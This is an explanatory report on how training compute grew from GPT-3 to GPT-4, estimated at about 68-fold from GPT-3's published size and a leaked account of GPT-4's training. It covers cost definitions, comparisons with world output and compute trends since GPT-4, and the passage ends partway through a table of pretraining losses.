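# Training compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and how much further it could grow as a share of world output

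## What training compute is and how it is compared with world output

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic that computers carry out to produce one artificial-intelligence model. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, released the language model GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in 2023, and by outside estimates it used roughly seventy times as much arithmetic to train GPT-4. Arithmetic on this scale requires specialised chips, buildings, electricity and a great deal of money, so the size of the world economy eventually limits how many more seventyfold increases are possible. Estimates of this limit depend on a few definitions, and a careless choice between two that sound reasonable can change the result by a factor of ten.

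### Training runs and FLOP

A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure that combines them with a piece of text to guess what comes next. The parameters start out random, so the first guesses are useless. In a training run, the developer's computers feed the model a batch of text and compare its guesses with the words that actually follow. They calculate whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would have improved the guesses, and adjust it in that direction. They repeat this with new batches through trillions of words.

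Nearly all of this work consists of multiplications and additions, each of which is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP ("floating-point" refers to the format in which computers store numbers with a fractional part). In the simplest designs, every parameter is used in the calculation for every word, so the total is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of words, and doubling both quadruples it. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that training GPT-4 took around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is a 2 followed by 25 zeros.

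FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second. Nvidia's H100, a chip designed for AI work, runs at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. One H100 at full speed would take more than 600 years to do the computation for GPT-4's training, so developers link thousands of chips into a cluster and divide the work among them.

No cluster runs at full speed for long, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI's figures for Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta trained with about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, show the size of the loss. Meta used 16,000 H100s for 72 days. At peak speed those chips could have performed about 10²⁶ operations in that time, so the run achieved some 40% of the peak. That percentage is the run's utilisation, and it completes a simple formula:

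training compute = peak speed of the cluster × utilisation × length of the run

The count covers only the run that produced the finished model. It excludes the compute developers use for experiments, failed runs, and answering users' questions after release.

### Why developers want more of it

Developers pay for larger training runs because of an empirical regularity called a scaling law. If they train a series of language models with more and more compute, and split the compute sensibly between a larger model and more text, the error in predicting the next word falls along a smooth curve. Each tenfold increase in compute removes roughly the same fraction of the error that can still be removed. A developer can therefore fit the curve to small, cheap runs and estimate how well an expensive one will predict text before paying for it. Scaling laws do not guarantee that a model that predicts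 text better will also write better software. That expectation rests on experience with past models. Epoch AI attributes a significant portion of recent gains in AI performance to growth in compute, and says developers have expanded training aggressively because those gains have been so predictable.

The shape of the curve also means that each equal step of progress takes more compute than the last, because progress depends on the factor by which compute grows. The seventyfold increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ more FLOP, while another seventyfold increase from GPT-4 would take well over 10²⁷ more.

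### Three meanings of "cost"

People who compare training with the economy use at least three costs, often without saying which. The amortised run cost is the part of a cluster's purchase price that one training run uses up, plus the cost of energy. The cluster capital cost is the full price of the chips, buildings and power equipment the run needs. AI capital expenditure is everything companies invest in AI chips and data centres in a year, whether the chips train models, run experiments or serve customers.

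These measures differ by large factors. If a company expects a cluster to last four years and trains a model on it for 100 days, the run uses up about 7% of the cluster's life. Leaving energy aside, the cluster's capital cost is therefore about fifteen times the amortised cost of the run. AI capital expenditure is broader still, because it covers many companies' clusters and most of what those clusters do.

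Published figures include both amortised and capital costs. In *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) used chip rental prices, which are similar to an amortised cost, and concluded that a run of 10²³ FLOP costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Epoch AI's figure of $35 billion for the largest AI data centre it knows of, a site at New Carlisle that it lists under Anthropic and Amazon, is a capital cost. Comparing one kind of figure with the other would make training look far cheaper or far more expensive than it is. The capital cost is the right figure for how much money somebody has to raise before the run can start, while the amortised cost is closer to what the model itself consumed, since the cluster does other work afterwards.

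### World output, and in which dollars

World output, also called gross world product, is the sum of all countries' gross domestic product (GDP) in a year. GDP adds up the value that each producer adds, so it counts a memory chip only once, even though the chip's maker sells it to Nvidia and Nvidia sells it again as part of a finished processor. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED page *Gross Domestic Product for World* (2026), which republishes World Bank data, states that GDP makes no deduction for depreciation. This suits the comparison with AI because chips go out of date within a few years, and both GDP and capital expenditure count their replacements.

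The International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecasts world output twice a year. Its October 2026 edition puts the 2026 total at just over $128 trillion at market exchange rates, according to Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026). The April edition had $126.3 trillion, in the tables of the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026). One per cent of world output is therefore about $1.3 trillion, and the gap between the two editions is too small to affect anything that follows. (The IMF itself warns that it prints its projections to the same number of digits as past data "solely for convenience".)

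The choice of exchange rate makes a bigger difference. A haircut or a month's rent costs far less in India than in the United States, so converting Indian incomes into dollars at the market rate makes Indians look poorer than they are. Economists correct for this with purchasing power parity, a set of artificial exchange rates at which a basket of goods would cost the same everywhere. This raises the IMF's April figure for world output in 2026 from $126.3 trillion to $222.8 trillion.

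| 2026 output | Total | 1% of it | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, market exchange rates | $128 trillion | $1.28 trillion | IMF, October, from Voronoi |
| World, purchasing power parity | $222.8 trillion | $2.23 trillion | IMF, April |
| United States | $32.64 trillion | $326 billion | IMF, October, from Voronoi |
| China, market exchange rates | $21.55 trillion | $216 billion | IMF, October, from Voronoi |

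The larger world total, measured at purchasing power, is better for comparing living standards but misleading for buying chips. AI processors trade across borders at roughly a world price, so low local prices in Mumbai don't make them cheaper for a firm there. The extra $96 trillion in the purchasing-power figure reflects cheap local services, which can't be exported to pay for chips. The trade is also concentrated, with the United States and China accounting for more than three-quarters of net import demand for chips and other AI equipment, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). The IMF makes a similar distinction in its own statistics, converting balance-of-payments data at market rates but weighting growth in the domestic economy by purchasing power.

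The argument for market exchange rates is weaker for the parts of a data centre other than the chips. Construction workers, land and much of the electricity are local, and a dollar builds more where they are cheap. Market rates therefore somewhat understate what a country like China could build with a given share of its output. They also change for reasons unrelated to production, so a fall in the dollar can raise world output in dollars even if the world produces no more. Market rates are still the better default because buyers cannot get the chips at local prices.

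Growth rates can also mislead. The IMF's headline forecast, 3.1% for 2026 in the October outlook, uses purchasing-power weights, which give more influence to fast-growing poorer countries. With market-rate weights, the April projection for 2026 was 2.6%. Both rates exclude inflation, while the dollar totals include it, which is a large part of why output in dollars rises by about 8% from 2025 to 2026.

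Many authors use US GDP instead of world output. This is a natural choice because American organisations developed 43 of the 81 large models that Rahman and colleagues catalogued. But the United States produces about a quarter of world output, so 1% of US GDP is about 0.25% of world output. American companies can also sell, borrow and raise capital abroad, which makes world output the looser limit. US GDP is the more relevant limit if most of the money has to come from a single country.

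### Dollars times compute per dollar

Everything that follows rests on one identity:

training compute = dollars spent × compute per dollar

The dollars can be split further, into a share of world output multiplied by world output. That leaves three quantities that could grow.

The share has a hard ceiling. Take a developer that spends 0.01% of world output, about $13 billion in 2026. It can multiply its spending by seventy once and arrive at 0.7%. If it does so again it arrives at 49%, which is already absurd, and a third time is arithmetically impossible. (The ceilings that anyone seriously proposes are much lower than 49%.)

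World output also grows, but slowly compared with training compute. In April, the IMF projected that it would reach $158.4 trillion in 2031, including inflation, which is 1.25 times the 2026 figure. A developer that kept spending the same share of world output would therefore spend only a quarter more dollars in 2031 than in 2026, while a single step the size of GPT-3 to GPT-4 requires seventy times more compute.

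Compute per dollar can rise without changing the share of world output spent on training. If next year's chip does twice as many operations for the same price, the same spending buys twice as much training compute. Engineers can also get more out of chips that a company already owns. An H100 runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a developer that manages to train in 8 bits doubles its FLOP without buying anything, although the FLOP count does not record that 8-bit operations are less precise. Physics and engineering limit how far compute per dollar can rise, but that limit cannot be expressed as a share of output. Spending and compute per dollar have both contributed to growth so far. Rahman and colleagues describe the rapid advance of the largest models as consistent with exponential growth in research investment and in hardware performance.

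The identity is easy to misuse because it is true by definition. One mistake is to confuse capital cost with amortised cost. Doubling the length of a run doubles the compute per dollar of capital cost, since the cluster's price has not changed, but it barely changes the compute per dollar of amortised cost, because the longer run uses up twice as much of the cluster. Another mistake is to treat the two factors as independent. If developers all try to buy ten times as many chips in one year, sellers will raise prices, and some of the extra dollars will buy no extra compute.

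The identity does not include better algorithms, which let a developer reach the same result with fewer FLOP. Forecasters who want to include them use "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for these improvements.

### The step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 as a unit

Scaling laws relate progress to *factors* of compute, so forecasters need a unit that multiplies, but a factor of seventy means little to most people on its own. GPT-3 and GPT-4 are more familiar. They came from the same company under the same name, less than three years apart, and many people have used both or seen what each could do. "Another jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4" therefore gives readers a quantity of compute and a rough sense of the improvement that came with it last time.

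In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI instead compared future growth in training compute with the longer gap between GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and GPT-4. It judged that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, would likely be feasible by 2030. That increase is a little over two steps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, since two such steps multiply compute by about 4,900.

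OpenAI changed more than the amount of compute between GPT-3 and GPT-4, including improving its methods, so another seventyfold step in compute may not produce an equally impressive result. As a measure of compute alone, the step is still useful for showing which differences in definition matter most. Replacing market exchange rates with purchasing power parity changes the answer by less than a seventh of a step. Confusing US GDP with world output changes it by about a third of a step. Confusing the amortised cost of a run with the capital cost of its cluster, which differ by the factor of fifteen worked out above, changes it by nearly two-thirds of a step.

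## How much compute GPT-3 and GPT-4 used, and what made up the difference

The GPT-3 figure behind the seventyfold ratio is much more reliable than the GPT-4 figure. OpenAI published GPT-3's training compute, and anyone can reproduce the number from the size of the model. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's training compute, and the commonly used estimate comes from a leaked industry report.

### GPT-3, from its published size

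Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, described GPT-3 as a model with 175 billion parameters. They trained it on 300 billion tokens. (A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit in which a language model takes in text.) Their appendix on compute uses a rule that has since become standard:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

With GPT-3's numbers, this comes to 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. The paper reports 3.14 × 10²³ because the exact parameter count is slightly below 175 billion.

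The 6 is the number of operations that training takes for each parameter and each token. To predict the next token, the computer multiplies each parameter by a number from the previous layer of the model and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations. It then works backwards from the error to find out how to adjust the parameters. For each parameter, it calculates how the error would change if the parameter changed. It also calculates how the error would change if the number from the previous layer changed, because it needs this to repeat the process one layer further back. Each of these two results takes a multiplication and an addition, so the backward pass takes four operations and the total is six.

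The rule leaves out part of attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the ones before it. These comparisons multiply numbers derived from the text by each other rather than by parameters, so a count of parameters misses them. GPT-3 had 96 layers, represented each token with 12,288 numbers and could process up to 2,048 tokens at a time. For a model with those dimensions, the comparisons add less than 3% to the rule's estimate.

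Some sources count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation, which halves the total. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to how it fills in its database of AI models, counts them as two, to match how chip makers usually state peak speeds. All the figures here do the same.

Two years after GPT-3, its training compute was still close to the top of the published range. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) tabulates the training compute of several model families. The largest model it lists is Google's PaLM, at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about eight times GPT-3's total. If the estimate for GPT-4 is right, it used eight times as much compute as PaLM.

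### GPT-4, from a leak

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave no model size, hardware, training compute or details of the data. OpenAI cited the competitive landscape and the safety implications of such models, in a passage reproduced on the LifeArchitect web page *GPT 4*. The report mentions compute only in relative terms, stating that OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with no more than a thousandth of its compute. If GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a thousandth is 2.1 × 10²², close to what OpenAI had used to train the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. That is a plausible amount of compute for a test model, but it does little to narrow the range of possible totals for GPT-4.

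In July 2023, the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis published *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023), a report that Patel and Wong said drew on information from many sources. The numbers were behind a paywall, but within about a day readers were posting them on Twitter and Pastebin, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023). According to a copy of the text in Metaverse Imagen's *GPT-4 Tokens*, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days at 32% to 36% utilisation, for a total of about 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

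The total follows from the other numbers. An A100 has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. With the middle of each range:

25,000 chips × 312 trillion FLOP/s × 34% × 95 days ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The low ends of the two ranges give 1.9 × 10²⁵, and the high ends give 2.4 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI, which also works from hardware and duration, estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵.

The leak also covered the model itself, so the rule used for GPT-3 can serve as a second route to the total. GPT-4 reportedly has about 1.8 trillion parameters, more than ten times as many as GPT-3, but it uses only some of them at a time. It is a "mixture of experts", a design in which large parts of the model exist in several alternative versions and each token passes through only a few of them. The Decoder reports 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, with two in use for any token. The leaked text puts the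 number of active parameters at about 280 billion and the training data at about 13 trillion tokens. Only active parameters take part in the arithmetic, so the total is 6 × 280 billion × 13 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. (Someone who put all 1.8 trillion parameters into the formula would get 1.4 × 10²⁶, more than six times too much.)

The parameter counts are also consistent. Two experts account for 222 billion of the 280 billion active parameters, which leaves 58 billion for the parts that every token shares. Sixteen experts plus those shared parts add up to 1.83 trillion, which matches the reported total.

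This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because every number comes from one report. If Patel and Wong knew the number of chips, days, parameters and tokens, they could have calculated the utilisation from them, and the two calculations of 2.2 × 10²⁵ would then have to agree. The figures are still plausible together. If somebody had invented the chip and token counts independently, the implied utilisation could easily have been 5% or 150%. It is about 34%, within the 30% to 50% that Epoch AI gives as typical for large distributed training runs.

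### How far to trust the estimate

Epoch AI sorts the compute estimates in its database into three grades. It gives GPT-4 as an example of the lowest, "Speculative", because the estimate relies on secondhand reports of the hardware and training time. Estimates in this grade have a 90% confidence interval of a factor of 31 in either direction. Taken literally, that puts GPT-4's training compute between 6.8 × 10²³ and 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or between 2 and 2,100 times GPT-3's.

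That band covers a whole class of estimates and is almost certainly too wide for this one. At the bottom of the band, OpenAI would have trained GPT-4 with about a quarter of the compute Google had used for PaLM. At the top, the run would have used 40% more compute than Epoch AI estimates for Grok-3, which xAI released two years later, and 25,000 A100s would have needed nearly eight years to finish it at the reported utilisation. Epoch AI labels the GPT-4 figure "Low-precision" in a separate list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and reserves "Speculative" for models it knows less about.

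The chips and training days reported in the leak give a tighter range. If OpenAI had achieved the same 20% utilisation as in the GPT-3 run (derived below), the total would be 1.3 × 10²⁵. SemiAnalysis' *The AI Brick Wall* puts the practical maximum for A100s at around 60%, which would give 3.8 × 10²⁵. GPT-4 would then have used between 41 and 122 times as much compute as GPT-3. The larger risk is that the leak is wrong about the chips or the days, and no outside document rules this out.

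Inflection, an American start-up, said that it trained its Inflection-2.5 model with 40% of GPT-4's compute. It had reported using 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the previous version, and Epoch AI assumes that Inflection-2.5 used at least as much because it performs better. That would put GPT-4's compute at 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP or more, a minimum within a fifth of the leaked figure. But Inflection may well have taken its figure for GPT-4's compute from the same leak, in which case this estimate is not independent evidence.

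Guesses from before the leak are more independent, but they varied widely. Shortly before GPT-4's release, a forecaster assumed 2,000 to 15,000 A100s running for one to six months and got a median of 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only 18 times GPT-3. Around the time of the release, another calculation based on a rumoured 25,000 A100s running for 90 days at 50% utilisation gave about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Both used the same formula, and most of the gap comes from the number of chips, which is also the figure for which outsiders depend most on the leak.

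In January 2022, Tamay (2022) asked forecasters on Metaculus *How many FLOPS will be used to train GPT-4*. The page shows a community estimate of 1.3 × 10²⁵ from 43 forecasters, and Metaculus resolved the question at 2.1 × 10²⁵ in October 2023. The page doesn't date the estimate, and forecasters could still change their answers after July 2023, so it may already reflect the leak rather than a good prediction made in 2022. The resolution wasn't an independent measurement either, because by then everyone was working from the same report.

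The estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 is probably right to within a factor of two or so, though the error could be larger. Dividing it by GPT-3's 3.14 × 10²³ gives a multiplier of 67, and the leaked figure of 2.15 × 10²⁵ gives 68. This report measures growth in steps the size of that multiplier, so a factor-of-two error would change the size of each step. It would change the number of steps in a given increase by less than a factor of two, because steps combine by multiplication. A 10,000-fold increase in compute is 2.2 steps if the multiplier is 68, 2.6 if it is 34, and 1.9 if it is 136.

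### Four hardware factors

In the formula for training compute, the cluster's peak speed is the number of chips times the speed of each, so the multiplier splits into four ratios.

The figures for GPT-3 come from *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021), a study by researchers at Google and Berkeley. OpenAI told them that its V100 chips, the Nvidia generation before the A100, each ran at 24.6 trillion FLOP/s while training GPT-3. The V100's peak is 125 trillion FLOP/s, so utilisation was just under 20%.

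| Factor | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | Ratio | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 10,000 | 25,000 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Peak speed per chip, trillion FLOP/s | 125 | 312 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Length of the run, days | 14.8 | 95 | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| Utilisation | 20% | 34% | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| All four together | | | 68 | 6.1 |

The last column converts the ratios into doublings, which can be added and so are easier to compare. Training compute doubled roughly six times between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The longer training run accounted for nearly half of those doublings, more chips and faster chips for a little over a fifth each, and better utilisation for the rest.

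However, two of GPT-3's four figures are inferences, and they matter most for the split. OpenAI never said how many chips it used or for how long. Patterson and colleagues took the figure of 10,000 chips from an Nvidia press release that they say "suggests" it. They then calculated that 10,000 chips running at 24.6 trillion FLOP/s would need 14.8 days to reach the published total. They point out that two weeks on 10,000 chips takes the same energy as 20 weeks on 1,000, so the choice did not affect their energy estimate.

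The number of chips multiplied by the number of days is fairly certain, at about 148,000 chip-days for GPT-3, though even this figure depends on the measured speed of the chips. *Carbontracker* (2020), written before OpenAI had shared its measurement, assumed a slightly faster version of the V100 running at its peak speed, and concluded that GPT-3 took the equivalent of 310 chips for 90 days. That is about 28,000 chip-days, less than a fifth of the total at the speed OpenAI measured. At that measured speed, a 90-day run would have needed about 1,640 V100s.

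GPT-4's run took some 2.4 million chip-days, 16 times as many as GPT-3's. How to divide this 16 between chips and days is uncertain. On the press-release figure it is 2.5 times the chips for 6.4 times as long. Had OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 1,640 chips for 90 days, it would be 15 times the chips for about the same length of time. The total of 68 is the same either way, and so is the amortised cost of the run, which depends on chip-days. The capital cost is very different. In the first case OpenAI needed a cluster with two and a half times as many chips, and in the second it needed one with fifteen times as many. People who use the GPT-3-to-GPT-4 step as a guide to how quickly developers can raise money should keep this in mind. (Microsoft announced a 10,000-chip supercomputer for OpenAI in May 2020, the month of the GPT-3 paper, which gives the larger cluster some support but doesn't prove that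 OpenAI used all of it for one run.)

The calculation also treats the four factors as separate, though they interact. As a run grows, each chip spends more time waiting for the others. In a simulator by Epoch AI, described by The Decoder, utilisation falls faster with run size on V100s than on newer chips. OpenAI could have trained a model of GPT-4's size on V100s, at a significantly higher cost. At GPT-3's utilisation, it would have needed about 100,000 of them for 95 days, and probably more, since utilisation would have dropped at that scale. Part of the increase attributed to utilisation in the table therefore comes indirectly from buying newer chips.

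The two utilisation figures may not measure the same thing, either. The leaked text attributes part of GPT-4's low utilisation to an "absurd number of failures", after which OpenAI had to restart from saved copies of the model, so the 34% figure includes time lost to breakdowns. GPT-3's 20% is based on the speed at which OpenAI said the chips ran the model, and may leave out such time. If so, the GPT-3 run occupied its chips for somewhat more than 148,000 chip-days, and utilisation improved by more than a factor of 1.7.

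### The same increase in parameters and text

The multiplier can also be split into growth in model size and growth in the amount of text. Active parameters rose from 175 billion to about 280 billion, a factor of 1.6. Tokens rose from 300 billion to about 13 trillion, a factor of 43. The product is 69, the same as before within rounding. So nearly all of the extra arithmetic came from processing more text rather than doing more work on each token.

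OpenAI trained GPT-3 on fewer than two tokens per parameter. Other developers used similarly low ratios at first. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on at most 325 billion tokens, according to a table in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. DeepMind then found that, for the same compute, a smaller model trained on more text predicts better. Its next model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.34 trillion tokens, or 19 tokens per parameter. GPT-4 reportedly used 46 tokens per active parameter.

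Patel and Wong attribute GPT-4's reported design to the cost of running the model after training. A company trains a model once but runs it for every user, and running it costs more when more parameters are active, so they argue that developers should train on even more text than DeepMind's result recommends. A mixture of experts also lowers the running cost by keeping most parameters idle for any given token. This cost gave OpenAI a reason to use GPT-4's larger training compute for more text rather than more active parameters.

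### Which factors can grow again

Another increase in compute of the same size would have to come from a different mix of sources, partly because utilisation can't exceed 100%. A second increase by a factor of 1.7 would bring utilisation from 34% to about 59%, almost exactly the maximum that SemiAnalysis gives for A100s. A third would bring it above 100%, which is impossible. Even perfect utilisation would be a gain of only a factor of 2.9 over 34%, and developers will never reach it.

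Run length has no such mathematical limit, but another 6.4-fold increase would stretch 95 days to more than 600, and better chips and methods would be available before the run ended. Developers have not made runs that long. Epoch AI assumes that GPT-4.5, the large model OpenAI released in 2025, trained for 90 to 165 days, and even the top of that range is less than twice the length of GPT-4's run.

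Developers can, by contrast, buy more chips as long as they have the money and somebody can make and power them, and each new generation is faster. The H100, the successor to the A100, is 3.2 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic, a larger gain than that from the V100 to the A100. Epoch AI estimates that the GPT-4.5 run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, or 1.6 to 4 times GPT-4's 25,000 chips.

On the press-release split, more chips and faster chips contributed 2.5 × 2.5, or about 6, to the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and both can grow again. A longer run and better utilisation contributed the other 6.4 × 1.7, or about 11. To repeat the step with H100s but without further gains in run length or utilisation, a developer would have to make up that factor of 11 with more hardware. It would need about 530,000 H100s, 21 times as many chips as GPT-4 took. The next seventyfold increase would therefore require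 a much larger capital outlay, relative to the last one, than the increase in FLOP alone suggests.

Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that Microsoft's existing Fairwater data centre in Atlanta could complete about 70 runs of GPT-4's size in the 90 to 100 days that OpenAI took for one. If a developer used the whole site for a single run of that length, the increase in compute over GPT-4 would match the increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and would come entirely from more and faster chips. No one has reported such a run.

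If a developer again put almost all of the increase in compute into training on more text, it would need about 560 trillion tokens, so more of the next increase would probably go into bigger models.

### Why other ratios circulate

Writers who compare GPT-3 with GPT-4 sometimes give a ratio of about 40. They get it by multiplying the increases in the number of chips (2.5 times), the peak speed of each chip (2.5 times) and the length of the run (6.4 times). This ratio is useful for comparing how much 16-bit computing capacity OpenAI reserved for each run, but it leaves out the extra arithmetic OpenAI got by using its chips better. The ratio of chip-days is only 16, because it also ignores that an A100 is faster than a V100.

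Sources also commonly give a round figure of 100 times. Patel and Wong write that OpenAI "wanted to scale 100x" from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which describes an intention. Epoch AI writes in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* that OpenAI scaled training compute by around 100 times with each generation until GPT-5. As an order-of-magnitude estimate, 100 is compatible with 68, but the difference compounds over repeated steps. Three increases of 68 times multiply compute by about 314,000, while three increases of 100 times multiply it by a million.

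The largest ratios are for effective compute, which also counts improvements in algorithms. Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI said in a 2024 podcast interview, AXRP's *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, that the compute needed for a given result falls by roughly a factor of three per year. Over the 2.8 years between the two releases, that compounds to a factor of about 22. Multiplying this by the 68-fold increase in training compute suggests that a developer using only the methods of 2020 would have needed about 1,500 times GPT-3's compute to match GPT-4.

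The factor of 22 is much less certain than the 68. The yearly rate compounds, so a small change in it matters. At 2.5 per year the combined ratio is about 900, and at 4 per year it is about 3,300. Sevilla illustrated his point with an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who estimated that GPT-2 had cost about $100,000 to train in 2019 and had just trained an equivalent model for about $700. The cost therefore fell by a factor of 143 in about five years, or 2.7 per year. That fall reflects cheaper computing as well as better algorithms, so the algorithmic part must have been slower than 2.7 per year. This suggests a rate somewhat below three, although one rough cost estimate can't settle the matter.

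The average rate for the whole field may also not fit these two models. Nobody outside OpenAI can measure how much its methods improved between 2020 and 2023. The leaked description shows some of the improvements, such as the mixture of experts and the shift towards more text, but those may have been worth more or less than the average.

Raw compute is the better unit for a comparison with world output, since it is what money buys from chip makers and power companies. Effective compute is closer to what users notice. Dividing a forecast in one unit by a step in the other gives the wrong number of steps. For example, a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute is less than 1.3 steps when measured against the effective-compute ratio of 1,500, but it appears to be 2.2 steps when measured against the raw-compute ratio of 68.

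### The yearly rate

The GPT-3 paper appeared at the end of May 2020 and GPT-4 in the middle of March 2023, 2.8 years later. A 68-fold increase in training compute over that time works out to 4.5-fold per year, or a doubling every five and a half months. Uncertainty about GPT-4's compute has a smaller effect on the annual rate than on the total, because the growth is spread over 2.8 years. If the true multiplier were half as large, 34, the rate would be 3.5-fold per year, and if it were twice as large, 136, the rate would be 5.8-fold.

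Release dates are an imperfect guide to when models were trained. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent the following months testing and adjusting it. Patterson and colleagues list GPT-3 as having run in 2020, so the two training runs were probably between 2.2 and 2.6 years apart, which implies that compute grew by a factor of 5 to 7 per year. The lower figure of 4.5, based on release dates, is still more useful for comparing with other models, since most have only a public release date. It also falls within the four- to fivefold yearly growth that Sevilla and his colleagues found for leading models.

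Only part of that pace came from factors that can keep growing. If the number of chips and their speed had grown as they did between the two models, but run length and utilisation had stayed the same, training compute would have risen 6-fold over the 2.8 years, or about 1.9-fold per year. Once runs lasted three months and utilisation had reached a third of the peak, developers who wanted compute to keep growing 4.5-fold per year had to add hardware more than twice as fast as OpenAI had between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

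## How far training compute has grown since GPT-4

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold per year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. Its largest estimate for a single training run is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in July 2025. That is 24 times GPT-4's compute. GPT-4 used 68 times as much compute as GPT-3, so on a log scale the increase from GPT-4 to Grok 4 is about three-quarters of the increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4 (68^0.75 ≈ 24).

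By late 2026, published compute estimates for the largest training runs were well below the earlier growth trend. xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, had kept pace with it, taking an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That was 22 times GPT-4's compute after a little under two years, or almost exactly fivefold growth per year. Grok 4 took barely more, and Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known run in September 2026. If the largest runs had kept growing fivefold per year from GPT-4, they would have reached about 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026. Even fourfold growth would have brought them to almost 4 × 10²⁷. Nobody has published an estimate near either number. Developers may have fallen behind the trend, or they may have stopped releasing enough information for outsiders to follow it, and there is evidence for both.

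### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Each earlier GPT had probably taken more compute than the one before it, but Epoch AI thinks it very likely that GPT-5 took less than GPT-4.5. If that pattern had continued, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

GPT-4.5's training compute is poorly known. Epoch AI lists it in one table as 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times GPT-4's, but marks the figure as low-precision. Epoch AI's hardware assumptions elsewhere imply a higher figure. Running 40,000 H100s for 90 days at 30% utilisation would give 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and running 100,000 for 165 days at 50% would give 7 × 10²⁶. GPT-4.5 could therefore have used anywhere from 3 to 34 times GPT-4's compute.

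The reversal came from a change in how developers divide compute between the stages of training. They first train a language model to predict text, which is called pretraining. Post-training then turns the result into a useful assistant. Since 2024, much of post-training has been reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts mathematics or programming problems, software checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Until about September 2024, most developers spent a hundred times more compute on pretraining than on post-training.

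Researchers then found ways to make reinforcement learning effective at a larger scale. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new methods let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining. In its illustration, a developer could match a model that took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training by spending only $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training. When post-training is 1% of the budget, tripling it adds little to the total cost, and Epoch AI thinks the gain was at least as large as from tripling pretraining. OpenAI therefore had an obvious reason to focus on post-training first.

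OpenAI could in principle have applied the new reinforcement learning methods to GPT-4.5, combining their benefits with those of a larger model. But reinforcement learning requires the model to produce enormous numbers of attempts, and a larger model takes more time and compute for each one. It also requires many test runs and a supply of good problems. OpenAI was short of time, because Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding, and it was short of chips. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 of them. Using that many for months, when OpenAI also needed chips for experiments and for its users, "would be pretty irresponsible", in You's words.

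Epoch AI made this argument from outside the company, but OpenAI has since published data that support it. For each of its models, OpenAI measures pretraining loss, the average error in predicting text that the model has not seen. The figures in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an article from November 2026 by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, include about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Reinforcement learning doesn't affect this number, as Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, compared the losses with scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. The results, as given in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his article, are striking:

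| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

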